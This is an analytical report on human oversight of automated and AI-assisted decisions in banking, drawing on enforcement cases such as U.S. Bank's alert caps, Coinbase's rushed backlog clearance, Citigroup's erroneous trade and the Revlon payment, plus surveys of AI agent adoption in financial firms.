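### Discretion and discrimination

Discrimination was a long-standing concern in US mortgage lending when borrowers applied in person and loan officers decided on approval and pricing. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Bartlett and colleagues (2019) as evidence that algorithmic lenders discriminate less. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because online applicants may differ from branch applicants and the lenders may differ in other ways too. A model can also repeat the unfairness in the past decisions it was trained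 on.

The missing-outcomes problem makes discrimination harder to detect. If an officer demands stronger evidence from women than from men before approving a loan, the women who get loans may repay more often than the men, while the creditworthy women the officer refused do not appear in the repayment data. A bank that checks only its default rates could mistake this for careful lending.

Human review can also make a model's decisions fairer. In the microloan experiment, combining more information with explanations reduced gender bias. Lu says that in *The Power of Disagreement*, people working with the algorithm rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. In the Joint Research Centre's laboratory experiment, however, professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice.

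### When there is no time for the call

The Chinese loan officers had time to learn things the AI did not know. Each approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, or about three per working day, not counting any applications they refused. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study had over 7,000 customers each on average, but they could leave the slider alone when they had nothing to add.

These studies mostly concern models that score or price a loan. None tests what happens when AI agents write the case files and produce more than people can examine before signing. The nearest evidence is the small loss during the Chinese lender's busiest hours, but it comes from officers who were still talking to applicants.

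Gathering private information also takes reviewers' time. If each of the fictional bank's 20 reviewers spent half an hour talking to a customer about every item, they could handle 12 items a day instead of 30, and the team would get through at most 240 of the agent's 2,000 items. If the bank instead asked them to review all 2,000, they would have 3.6 minutes for each item and would have to cut out the conversations in which they were most likely to learn something new.

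## Enforcement records: what firms did when alerts outgrew their staff

Three US firms had more alerts than their staff could review, and each responded differently, according to details regulators later published. U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its software could produce. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase hired contractors to clear its alerts in a hurry. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, let its alerts wait.

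Most of these cases predate banks' use of AI agents, but the division of work was similar, with software producing alerts that people had to clear. An alert only prompts an investigation, though. It gives staff no conclusion to rely on, as an agent's finished file does, so automation bias probably played little part. The cases mainly show the effects of a reviewer shortage alone.

### U.S. Bank: capping the alerts

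U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called Searchspace. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the program to produce a certain number of alerts each month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank also had 22 rules that searched for particular patterns, and it capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

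Unlike a minimum risk score, a cap can exclude a transaction because more transactions matched the rule that month. Suppose a bank allows one rule 500 alerts a month, and the program keeps the most suspicious. If 1,000 transactions match the rule in March, investigators see the top half. If 2,000 match in April, they see only the top quarter, so a transaction that would have reached an investigator in March may not reach one in April. The investigators receive 500 alerts in both months, so they may not notice the difference.

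Another setting stopped the rules from raising a new alert on any account that had had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. The bank also failed to examine many of the alerts that the system did raise. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, had triggered alerts and that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

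For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It still had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and competitors were hiring its investigators away because it paid below the market rate. One employee noted that staffing levels increasingly determined how many alerts the team worked, and added, "This is a risk item." FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts to match staffing reckless.

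### Testing below the cut-off

U.S. Bank knew from its own tests that it was missing suspicious activity. From 2007 to April 2012, staff sampled alerts that fell just below the limits and investigated them as they would any other alert. If almost none of these alerts leads to a report, the limits are probably reasonable, but if many do, the bank is leaving out activity that it should report.

In November 2011, the bank's anti-money-laundering staff concluded that an average of 50% of the below-threshold transactions tested over the past year had led to a report. The thresholds were therefore excluding transactions that the bank should have reported. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests instead.

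The fictional bank in the queue models also reviewed only its riskiest items, so limiting review is not always a mistake. But a bank that limits review needs to keep checking the items it leaves out. U.S. Bank had evidence that its limits were much too tight, kept them because they saved on staff, and then stopped collecting the evidence.

The 50% figure comes from tests of alerts just below the limits. Alerts further down were probably less suspicious, so the share of all suppressed alerts that deserved a report was probably lower. When the bank later re-examined old transactions, it generated more than 24,000 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That review also covered problems unrelated to the caps, so its rate is not directly comparable with the 50% figure. To estimate how much a cut-off misses in total, a bank would have to sample alerts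 at several depths below it.

The sample also needs to be large enough. Around 2014, a consultant examined 68 accounts that the rules had flagged but the limits had excluded, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 27% and 50%. That range is wide, but even 27% would be a reason to lower the cut-off.

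Testing below a cut-off cannot find activity that the software never examined. U.S. Bank let non-customers send money from its branches through a large money-transfer company, but left those transfers out of its automated monitoring. When it reviewed six months of transfers through that company, it filed 431 late reports covering more than $12 million.

The bank's validation of the software was largely a formality. The OCC had asked for an independent validation of Searchspace, but the employee who managed the program wrote it and asked a colleague to read and sign it. The manager assured the colleague that signing did not mean claiming to have validated anything. The manager also said that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and that "you are sufficient" until regulators insisted on one.

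Altogether, the bank traced 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity, to its suppression of alerts. In February 2018, FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million and the OCC imposed one of $75 million. The bank's parent company also agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deal in which prosecutors suspended criminal charges. These sums overlap because FinCEN required only $70 million of its penalty as a separate payment and counted money paid under the other settlements towards the rest. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the total at $613 million, including a penalty from the Federal Reserve.

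### The penalty against Michael LaFontaine

In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his tenure. Paul, Weiss says this was the first time FinCEN had penalised a bank compliance officer for a role in such failures. According to Banking Dive, Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, said subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised".

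FinCEN's 2018 assessment of the bank describes many such warnings. In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff numbers had barely changed while the work had grown. The memo called the team "stretched dangerously thin" and said an increase in the number of alerts worked was "imminent and necessary". It added that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should work more alerts because of the below-threshold tests. A 2009 memo projected a 47% rise in alerts and a 123% rise in law enforcement inquiries.

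The anti-money-laundering officer wrote again in April 2010 and asked to discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer instead set the monitoring to match the bank's existing staff. The OCC warned the bank several times that managing its monitoring this way would get it into trouble.

The chief compliance officer actively resisted later warnings. When new officials took over the anti-money-laundering programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the bank's monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. That December, the new anti-money-laundering officer emailed concerns about the unmonitored money transfers to the chief compliance officer, who dismissed them and reprimanded the officer for emailing them. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps and the risk of fines. The chief compliance officer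 removed the references to the caps and added favourable material.

The 2018 assessment identifies these officials only by job title, so it does not establish which of the memos LaFontaine received or which of these acts were his. It does show that the bank's problem was its settings and its hiring. Investigators could not have corrected either, even by examining every alert perfectly, which is a reason to penalise an executive instead of the people who closed the files.

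### Coinbase: clearing the backlog in a hurry

Coinbase's business grew much faster than its compliance team. Compared with January 2020, 15 times as many customers signed up in May 2021, and there were 25 times as many transactions in November 2021. These figures come from *Consent Order* (2023), Coinbase's settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which licenses the company. When NYDFS examined Coinbase in 2020, it found serious weaknesses. Coinbase began to fix them, but by the end of 2021 more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old. More than 14,000 customers were also waiting for the closer background checks that higher-risk customers require.

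Coinbase told the department in late 2021 that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" them. The training was not suited to so many people, and Coinbase did not properly track who attended. The contracting firms did not always check their own work to Coinbase's standard, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

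In March 2022, Coinbase's own quality reviews found serious problems with some of the contractors' work. In April, Coinbase reported to the department that it had resolved the backlog. In May, it hired an audit firm to examine the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. The auditors reported in July that more than half of the alerts they sampled failed the quality check. The failure rate was 96% in a sample of 186 alerts of one kind from one contractor, and 73% in a sample of one kind from another.

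Coinbase did not tell the department about these problems until July, although it had signed an agreement in February that put its compliance work under an independent monitor. It decided to re-review about 11,000 alerts handled by the first contractor and, in August, about 41,000 handled by the second. The total, about 52,000 alerts, was more than half the size of the original backlog.

A decision that failed the quality check may still have been right, since a contractor may have correctly closed an innocent alert without recording the reason. The order does not include the number of the 52,000 alerts that led to a report after the second review, so the failure rates cannot be converted into a detection rate. Still, when 96% of a sample fails, the completed reviews are not good evidence that anyone examined the activity properly.

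The delays also held up reports to the authorities. NYDFS found that Coinbase filed many suspicious activity reports months after first learning of the activity, in some cases more than six months after. The activity in the backlog included possible money laundering, possible drug trafficking and suspected dealings in child sexual abuse material. Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, to spend another $50 million on compliance within two years, and to keep the monitor for at least another year.

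Like Coinbase when it used contractors, a bank that plans to clear an alert backlog with AI agents would be adding a large amount of capacity of unknown quality while under pressure to reduce the number of open alerts. Coinbase measured the quality of the contractors' work after they had closed tens of thousands of alerts. A bank using contractors or agents could instead have experienced staff recheck the first few hundred closures before it lets the rest proceed.

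### Block: letting the alerts wait

Block's alert backlog grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025). The company had failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alert numbers and staffing. It had also introduced new monitoring tools, which produced more alerts. Better detection can therefore make review worse if a firm doesn't also hire enough people to handle the extra alerts.

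Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a report. NYDFS examined reports filed between February 2021 and September 2022 and found that the average case investigation began 70 days after the alert. The average report was filed 129 days after the alert, so more than half of the delay came before the investigation started. Some reports took more than a year. These averages cover only alerts that led to a report, so they exclude any that were still waiting.

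Regulators described Shinhan Bank's anti-money-laundering department as chronically understaffed and linked this to a sizable backlog and late reports, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*.

In April 2025, Block agreed to pay New York $40 million and to hire an independent monitor, chosen by the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), for at least a year. The monitor must assess whether Block's measures will prevent another backlog and check a sample of transactions for suspicious activity that Block failed to report. NYDFS credited Block with already hiring more compliance staff and spending heavily to clear its backlogs. The order does not set a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum waiting time, so it leaves much to the monitor's judgement. Separately, regulators from 48 states and Washington DC required Block to pay about $80 million, according to the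 Massachusetts Division of Banks.

A later settlement, the Maryland Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Consent Decree* (2026), requires Block to investigate promptly when a Cash App customer reports an error such as an unauthorised payment. It matches agreements with more than 40 other states. If Block cannot finish within ten business days, it must provisionally credit the customer with the disputed amount. This follows an existing US rule on electronic payments. A backlog of disputes therefore costs the firm money almost immediately, whereas it may pay nothing for a backlog of money-laundering alerts until a regulator finds it.

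### Later cases, including software that chose what people saw

Bank of America used software called Event Processor to group related alerts and give each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more went to investigators, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the bank's brokerage, Merrill Lynch. The firm's analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to reports if reviewed. It did not lower the threshold until December 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026).

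Merrill, a Bank of America unit, agreed in June 2026 to pay $7.5 million over hundreds of missing reports, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The bank told Private Banker International that it maintains "rigorous" anti-money-laundering practices and continually improves its systems. An earlier OCC order against Bank of America had criticised its thresholds for opening investigations and its resources for carrying them out (OCC, 2024). In October 2026, the US Treasury announced penalties of $1.21 billion against the bank for anti-money-laundering lapses and alleged sanctions violations (Appel, 2026).

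Merrill's case is the closest of these to AI triage, because software scored the alerts and people never reviewed the groups that scored too low. The SEC describes a numerical scoring system, not an AI agent, but a bank could also use below-threshold testing on the alerts that an agent closes. The bank would have to repeat the test after every significant change to the agent, since a new version may rank the same alerts differently.

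Any threshold will miss some reportable cases, so finding a few below it does not prove that it is wrong. The public accounts of the Merrill case do not give the share of lower-scoring groups that warranted a report, so Merrill's threshold is harder to judge than U.S. Bank's, where the figure was 50%. The stronger criticism is that Merrill knew about the problem for more than three and a half years before the threshold changed.

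Alerts can also fail to appear because the software never receives the data. The law firm Troutman describes a $125 million FinCEN penalty, the largest on any broker-dealer, against a firm that left more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion unmonitored. The firm had failed to fix monitoring faults identified in a 2018 order.

### What managers could not see

Each response would have affected a simple count of unreviewed alerts differently.

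| Response | What the count would show | What it would leave out | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank capped its alerts | A workload that suited the staff | Suspicious activity that never became an alert | Tests below the cut-off and a review of old transactions |
| Coinbase hurried its reviews | A backlog that disappeared within months | Poor reviews of alerts marked as cleared | Rechecks of a sample of cleared alerts |
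| Block let its alerts wait | A large and growing backlog | What the unopened alerts contained | The dates of alerts, investigations and reports |

Letting alerts wait was the easiest of the three responses for managers to notice. Anyone at Block who looked at the number of open alerts could have seen that something was wrong, though not how serious the unread cases were. At Coinbase, a manager who looked only at that number in April 2022 would have thought the problem was solved. At U.S. Bank, managers would have seen little sign of trouble in that number at any time, and someone had removed mention of the caps from the chief executive's presentation.

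This is a good reason not to judge a review team mainly by its backlog. Capping alerts and hurrying reviews can both shrink the backlog while making the review worse. A bank that sets a backlog target should also sample items below its cut-off and recheck some that staff have closed. The age of the queue matters too, and Reid and colleagues recommended tracking it, because a stable backlog can still contain alerts that nobody has opened for a year.

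### How far to trust the orders

Enforcement records would not include a bank that capped its alerts, tested below the cut-off and found almost nothing, or one that capped its alerts carelessly and escaped notice. The cases therefore show that all three responses can go badly wrong, but not how often they do.

The counts of missed reports are also hard to interpret. A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, and most of the activity behind these late reports may never have led to a conviction. Staff who re-examine old transactions under a regulator's supervision have good reason to file when in doubt, which could inflate the total. But U.S. Bank's reviews mostly covered six-month periods, while the caps lasted for years, so its 2,121 late reports probably understate what it missed.

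Nearly all the facts come from settlements, and the firms accepted those facts to different degrees. U.S. Bank formally admitted certain facts and promised not to contradict them in public. Coinbase acknowledged failures in its customer checks and monitoring. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and Block denied any wrongdoing in the 2026 settlement with the states. A firm may settle because fighting would cost more, and the regulator has no reason to include facts that favour the firm.

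The dates and counts in the enforcement records are probably the most reliable parts, since they generally come from the firms' own files. Statements about motive are less certain. For example, FinCEN asserts that U.S. Bank stopped its tests because they exposed a continuing problem. The internal memos make this plausible, but no court tested the claim at trial.

The orders also contain little about how well people reviewed alerts when they had enough time. Coinbase's samples come from a rushed clean-up by poorly trained contractors, and the U.S. Bank and Block orders mainly concern alerts that were missing or late. A bank that hired enough reviewers would avoid these failures, but its staff could still approve items without really checking them.

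## Enforcement and court records: approvals given without a real check

In the backlog cases, suspicious activity reached a reviewer late or not at all. In three other well-documented cases, the item reached a person who approved it without noticing what was wrong or without reading most of it. These cases are a Citigroup trading error in London, a mistaken payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and the mass signing of US foreclosure documents. None involved modern AI, but each had a human approval step like those banks now propose for AI agents.

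### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one pop-up

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The FCA is the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.)

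The trader did check the size, using a field on the screen that normally displayed the order's value. The field's price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field read −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling down. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure. It read,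 "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

The trader then clicked "OK" in one more short box to confirm the remaining orders. The box showed their total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

| Control | Value stopped | Value still in play |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on the order for each stock | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and the final confirmation | None | $196 billion |
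| Rejections because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The hard limits blocked any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. London had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. London already blocked orders sent straight to exchanges if they exceeded 95% of a stock's average daily trading, and applying that rule to this order would also have cancelled all of it.

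The people assigned to watch the orders did not stop them either. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, it was answering clients' questions about the fall and trying to find the cause by calling other trading desks and reading newswires. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

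The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while using a separate risk screen to check a junior colleague's entry. The screen showed a fast-growing $800 million bet against shares when it should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in shares. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks had briefly fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and might have lost far more if its trading algorithm had not been set to spread the sales over the rest of the day.

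In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes the PRA's fine as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. That fine covers four years of weak trading controls, not just one morning. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in this order system were appropriate. That November, a trader on the same desk clicked through a pop-up that turned out to be important, and explained that traders often saw it because of data problems. The loss was small, and the pop-up was not changed.

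### Revlon: three reviewers with the same false belief

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, passed on Revlon's payments to the lenders behind a $1.8 billion loan. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them some interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, the full amount that Revlon still owed. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described how this happened in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), drawing on the findings of the trial judge, Jesse Furman.

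Revlon was moving some of its lenders into a new loan. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to record this in Citibank's loan software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal "wash account", because the software would otherwise pay it out by default.

Citibank had a "six-eye" rule, under which three people had to approve such a payment. An employee of the outsourcing company Wipro entered it, a Wipro manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager gave the final approval. According to the software's instructions, the employee should have entered the wash account in three boxes, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The employee filled in only "principal", and all three people believed that this was enough to keep the principal in the bank.

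The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the same warning would have appeared had the payment been set up correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The warning did not give the amount, the one fact that could have exposed the mistake.

Each reviewer could check the entry against what they thought the software required and find that it matched. This is an extreme case of reviewers missing the same errors, and a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

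Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money to cover the interest. A rule that held any payment larger than the amount the borrower had sent would have caught the error, regardless of what the staff believed about the boxes.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but managers acting for others refused to return more than $500 million. In February 2021, Judge Furman ruled that those lenders could keep the money. Under a New York rule, someone who is owed money and receives it by mistake may keep it if they had no notice of the mistake. Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made this error.

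The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. When Citibank sent the money, the loan was not due for another three years, and traders were buying and selling shares of it at 20% to 30% of face value because they thought Revlon was deeply insolvent. Citibank won, but for two years it did not know whether it would recover half a billion dollars.

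### Robo-signing: 400 documents a day

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, it can file an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms what the borrower owes. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), an employee of the mortgage company GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 affidavits and other documents a month, and that about 400 new requests arrived each day.

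An eight-hour day without breaks allows 72 seconds for each of 400 documents. Stephan estimated that an affidavit of the kind used in the Maine case took him five to ten minutes, but even at five minutes each, he could have signed only 96 in a day. Either his estimate was too high or most of the other documents got only a few seconds.

The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that Stephan had admitted he never read the paperwork, but he testified that he compared the main figures in every such affidavit with GMAC's computer system and looked at the borrower's name, the due date and whether he had authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs or know whether they were true. The affidavit in the Maine case stated that a true copy of the borrower's loan note was attached, but Stephan did not check attachments. He also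 did not appear before the notary who certified his signature.

Stephan said he relied on the outside lawyers who drafted the affidavits to make sure they were accurate. But the lawyers needed a witness from GMAC to confirm the facts, and he knew the judge would rely on what he signed. GMAC did not pay Stephan by the document, and he believed he was following its procedures. He had trained for the job by spending three days beside a colleague, with no written materials. This looks much more like a job designed to produce signatures than like one employee skipping checks.

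Other companies worked similarly. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase, who had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". She and her fellow managers signed about 18,000 documents a month.

GMAC's parent, by then called Ally, halted evictions in 23 states. In February 2012, Ally, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses in handling mortgages. About $20 billion of it was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts, and investors who owned the loans bore some of that cost. The other $5 billion was cash, including about $1.5 billion for people who had lost their homes. They received a little under $1,500 each. Criminal punishment was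 rare, but in 2013 a federal judge sentenced the former president of DocX, a company that had produced over a million falsely signed mortgage documents, to five years in prison.

The testimony shows that the courts were relying on a check that had mostly not taken place. It is not evidence of how many errors a careful reader would have found, because an affidavit that nobody read properly may still have been true. Many of these borrowers had stopped paying, and the amounts may usually have been right.

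### Hard limits compared with warnings

At Citigroup, hard limits and automatic suspensions stopped orders worth about $411 billion, while the warnings stopped nothing. A hard limit works even when the trader is in a hurry, misled by another screen or used to clicking through pop-ups. This is probably the most useful lesson of the three cases for a bank deciding how to control a fast-acting system.

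But hard limits catch only errors that break a preset rule. After the incident, Citigroup gave London a $4 billion limit on baskets, almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one extra zero and ordered a $580 million sale, that limit would not have blocked it, and the only check would have been a soft warning. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also block large trades that clients wanted.

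People raise limits that get in their way, so a hard limit works only if the people it restrains cannot change it. In March 2020, during the wild market swings at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup raised the price move at which a control suspended selling of a stock from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the 2022 incident, in which the control suspended only eight orders. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit.

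Warnings make more sense when the right answer depends on information the software does not have, such as whether a client asked for a very large trade. They become less effective when they appear too often, because a trader who overrides every one is almost always right. A bank that records overrides can find the warnings that traders always override and remove them or make them more selective. Citigroup's auditors had pointed out that it was not monitoring overrides, so it had little basis for deciding which warnings to change.

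### What a better screen or a better AI would fix

A better screen would probably have prevented the Revlon payment. All three people knew that only interest should go out, so if the last page had shown that $894 million was about to leave the bank, at least one of them would very likely have stopped. They were paying attention and wanted the right result, but they were checking settings on a screen that didn't show what those settings would do.

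Citigroup's case is less clear. The FCA criticised the pop-up's poor design, and a single line comparing the order with the desk's usual trades would have been much better than 711 messages. But the final confirmation was already short and included the total, and the trader approved it anyway. By then the trader had seen a figure that seemed to confirm the right size and had just dismissed a long list of warnings. A clearer screen might have helped, but I would not rely on it in place of the basket limit.

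An AI checker could also have helped in both cases, by comparing the trader's order with the client's request, or the Revlon entry with the software's instructions. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating. Automation removes typing mistakes, but if the staff who misunderstood the three boxes had written the automated procedure, it would have repeated their mistake on every similar loan. An AI that reduces the number of warnings also has to keep the right ones. Citigroup's monitoring software had already cut 234 alerts to eight.

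Neither an AI check nor forced scrolling would have done much about robo-signing. An AI could compare every paragraph of an affidavit with the lender's records, which would probably make affidavits more accurate. But the employee would still be swearing to facts he had not checked, and he would have even less reason to read the affidavit. Forcing him to scroll to the last page would not make him read it either. A lender could give each signer far fewer documents and enough time to check them, or it could ask courts to accept an honest description of an automated check in place of a personal oath.

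### What carries over to AI agents

In all three cases, people supplied the wrong number, the incomplete entry or the unread statement, and the software worked as designed. An AI agent can introduce errors of its own, and they may look more plausible. It may be more likely to leave a linked account out of a well-written file than to sell 7,000 times too many shares, and no limit on amounts would catch that omission.

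Limits on single actions are also a weak control over an agent that takes thousands of them. At Citigroup, 291 orders each fell within the hard limits but together came to $196 billion. Suppose a bank lets an agent refund up to $500 without approval, and the agent misreads the refund policy in 20,000 disputes. It could pay out $10 million without breaking the limit. The bank would also need a limit on the daily total.

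Errors are also easier to stop when actions take effect slowly. Citigroup's trader could cancel most of the order because the algorithm sold slowly, while the Revlon money was gone before anyone noticed. A bank can similarly delay an agent's larger or less reversible actions. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check independent evidence, as the trader did on the risk screen. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary is in much the same position as the three people who approved the Revlon payment.

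Stephan's job is the closest to that of someone who approves an agent's work. He received finished documents, compared a few figures and signed. An investigator who receives hundreds of drafted reports could easily slip into the same routine, especially if the drafts are usually right. A bank can look for this in its approval logs by dividing each reviewer's working hours by the number of items approved. If the average is shorter than the time it takes to read one item, the reviewer cannot be checking them all. A longer average would not prove that the reviewer read them, so the bank would still need to test by planting errors in some items.

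## Surveys and supervisory findings on AI agents now used in banks

Banks' approval logs are internal, so outsiders have to judge current practice mainly from surveys, banks' public statements and supervisors' reports. These sources are better evidence of how many firms use agents than of how well anyone checks the agents' work.

### How many firms use agents

The broadest figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to Fintech News Switzerland, the Centre surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, made up of 29% still running pilots and 23% that had gone further. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), from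 the Centre's parent, Cambridge Judge Business School, more cautiously describes the 52% as "already experimenting" with agents.

The 52% figure also depends on the mix of respondents. Of the 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms) in the sample, 57% were adopting agents, compared with 45% of the 149 traditional institutions. The 45% figure is the better guide to established banks.

The UK figures are more recent and much higher. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth industry survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), in October. It found that 86% of firms used AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*), up from 75% in the 2024 survey (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high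 degree of autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*), which cited the Financial Times. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% means roughly two firms.

The two surveys covered different countries and different kinds of firm, so the difference between 52% and 80% does not measure growth. Both also count firms rather than decisions, so a bank with one agent that summarises meetings counts the same as a bank whose agents close thousands of alerts a week.

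### What banks say they leave to people

Banks' reluctance to let AI act alone is clearest in trading. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网, and fewer than 10% of the firms in the UK survey expected agents to execute trades within a year.

The public statements about alert handling are vaguer. CommBank's staff approve fraud rules, and the FIS agent escalates its highest-risk cases, so people are involved in both but don't review every payment or alert.

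Mills found that retail financial firms had mostly kept humans in the loop, and that their early systems had limited autonomy. The finding draws on 140 written submissions and meetings, so it partly reflects how firms describe themselves. Mills's examples of what AI could do range from summarising a new customer's identity checks, to recommending small-business loans, to investigating suspicious activity and drafting the report for an analyst to approve. The FIS agent already does much of that investigation.

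Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a bank already approved small loans by computer and now uses a newer AI model to do it, the change removes no one from the process. A bank can therefore use more AI without reducing human review. Raising the score at which an alert reaches an investigator, on the other hand, can reduce review sharply without any new AI.

Banks have probably gone furthest with AI in software development. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of firms had fully deployed AI for it, more than for any other use, and Mills gives coding as the example of work where people may already be approving what an agent has done. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that manual review is becoming less effective because AI now produces so much code so quickly. This is the Centre's judgement, not a measured detection rate, but it is consistent with the coding experiment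 in which people missed 61% of silent defects even with no backlog to review.

Many firms also know little about the systems they are reviewing. In the UK survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's safety assurances. A reviewer at such a firm may not know which mistakes the system tends to make, and whoever plants test errors there will have to guess which ones are realistic.

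### Whether adoption is overstated

*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), a feature in the trade publication Risk.net, advises readers to treat banks' claims about AI agents skeptically, because adoption has no clear definition and there is no agreed way to measure the return.

The UK figures give some support to the complaint about definitions. If 86% of firms use AI and 80% have deployed agents, then about 93% of the firms that use AI have an agent. That is hard to believe unless "agent" includes assistants that can search a few internal databases, as well as systems that carry a case from start to finish. Similarly, more than half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet firms in this group still reported high maturity in agentic AI. Some of them are small, and packaged agents can be cheap, but a large bank could not rebuild its alert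 handling on that budget.

Firms keen on AI may also have been more likely to answer, and managers who have just bought an agent have little reason to call it disappointing.

techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) takes the opposite view. It says the deployments it documents, including agents that detect fraud during calls to contact centres, are live production systems with measurable results. techUK, a technology trade association, represents companies that sell such systems and chose which deployments to document, so its examples are evidence that working agents exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. The sceptics' case is about the typical firm, so both could be right.

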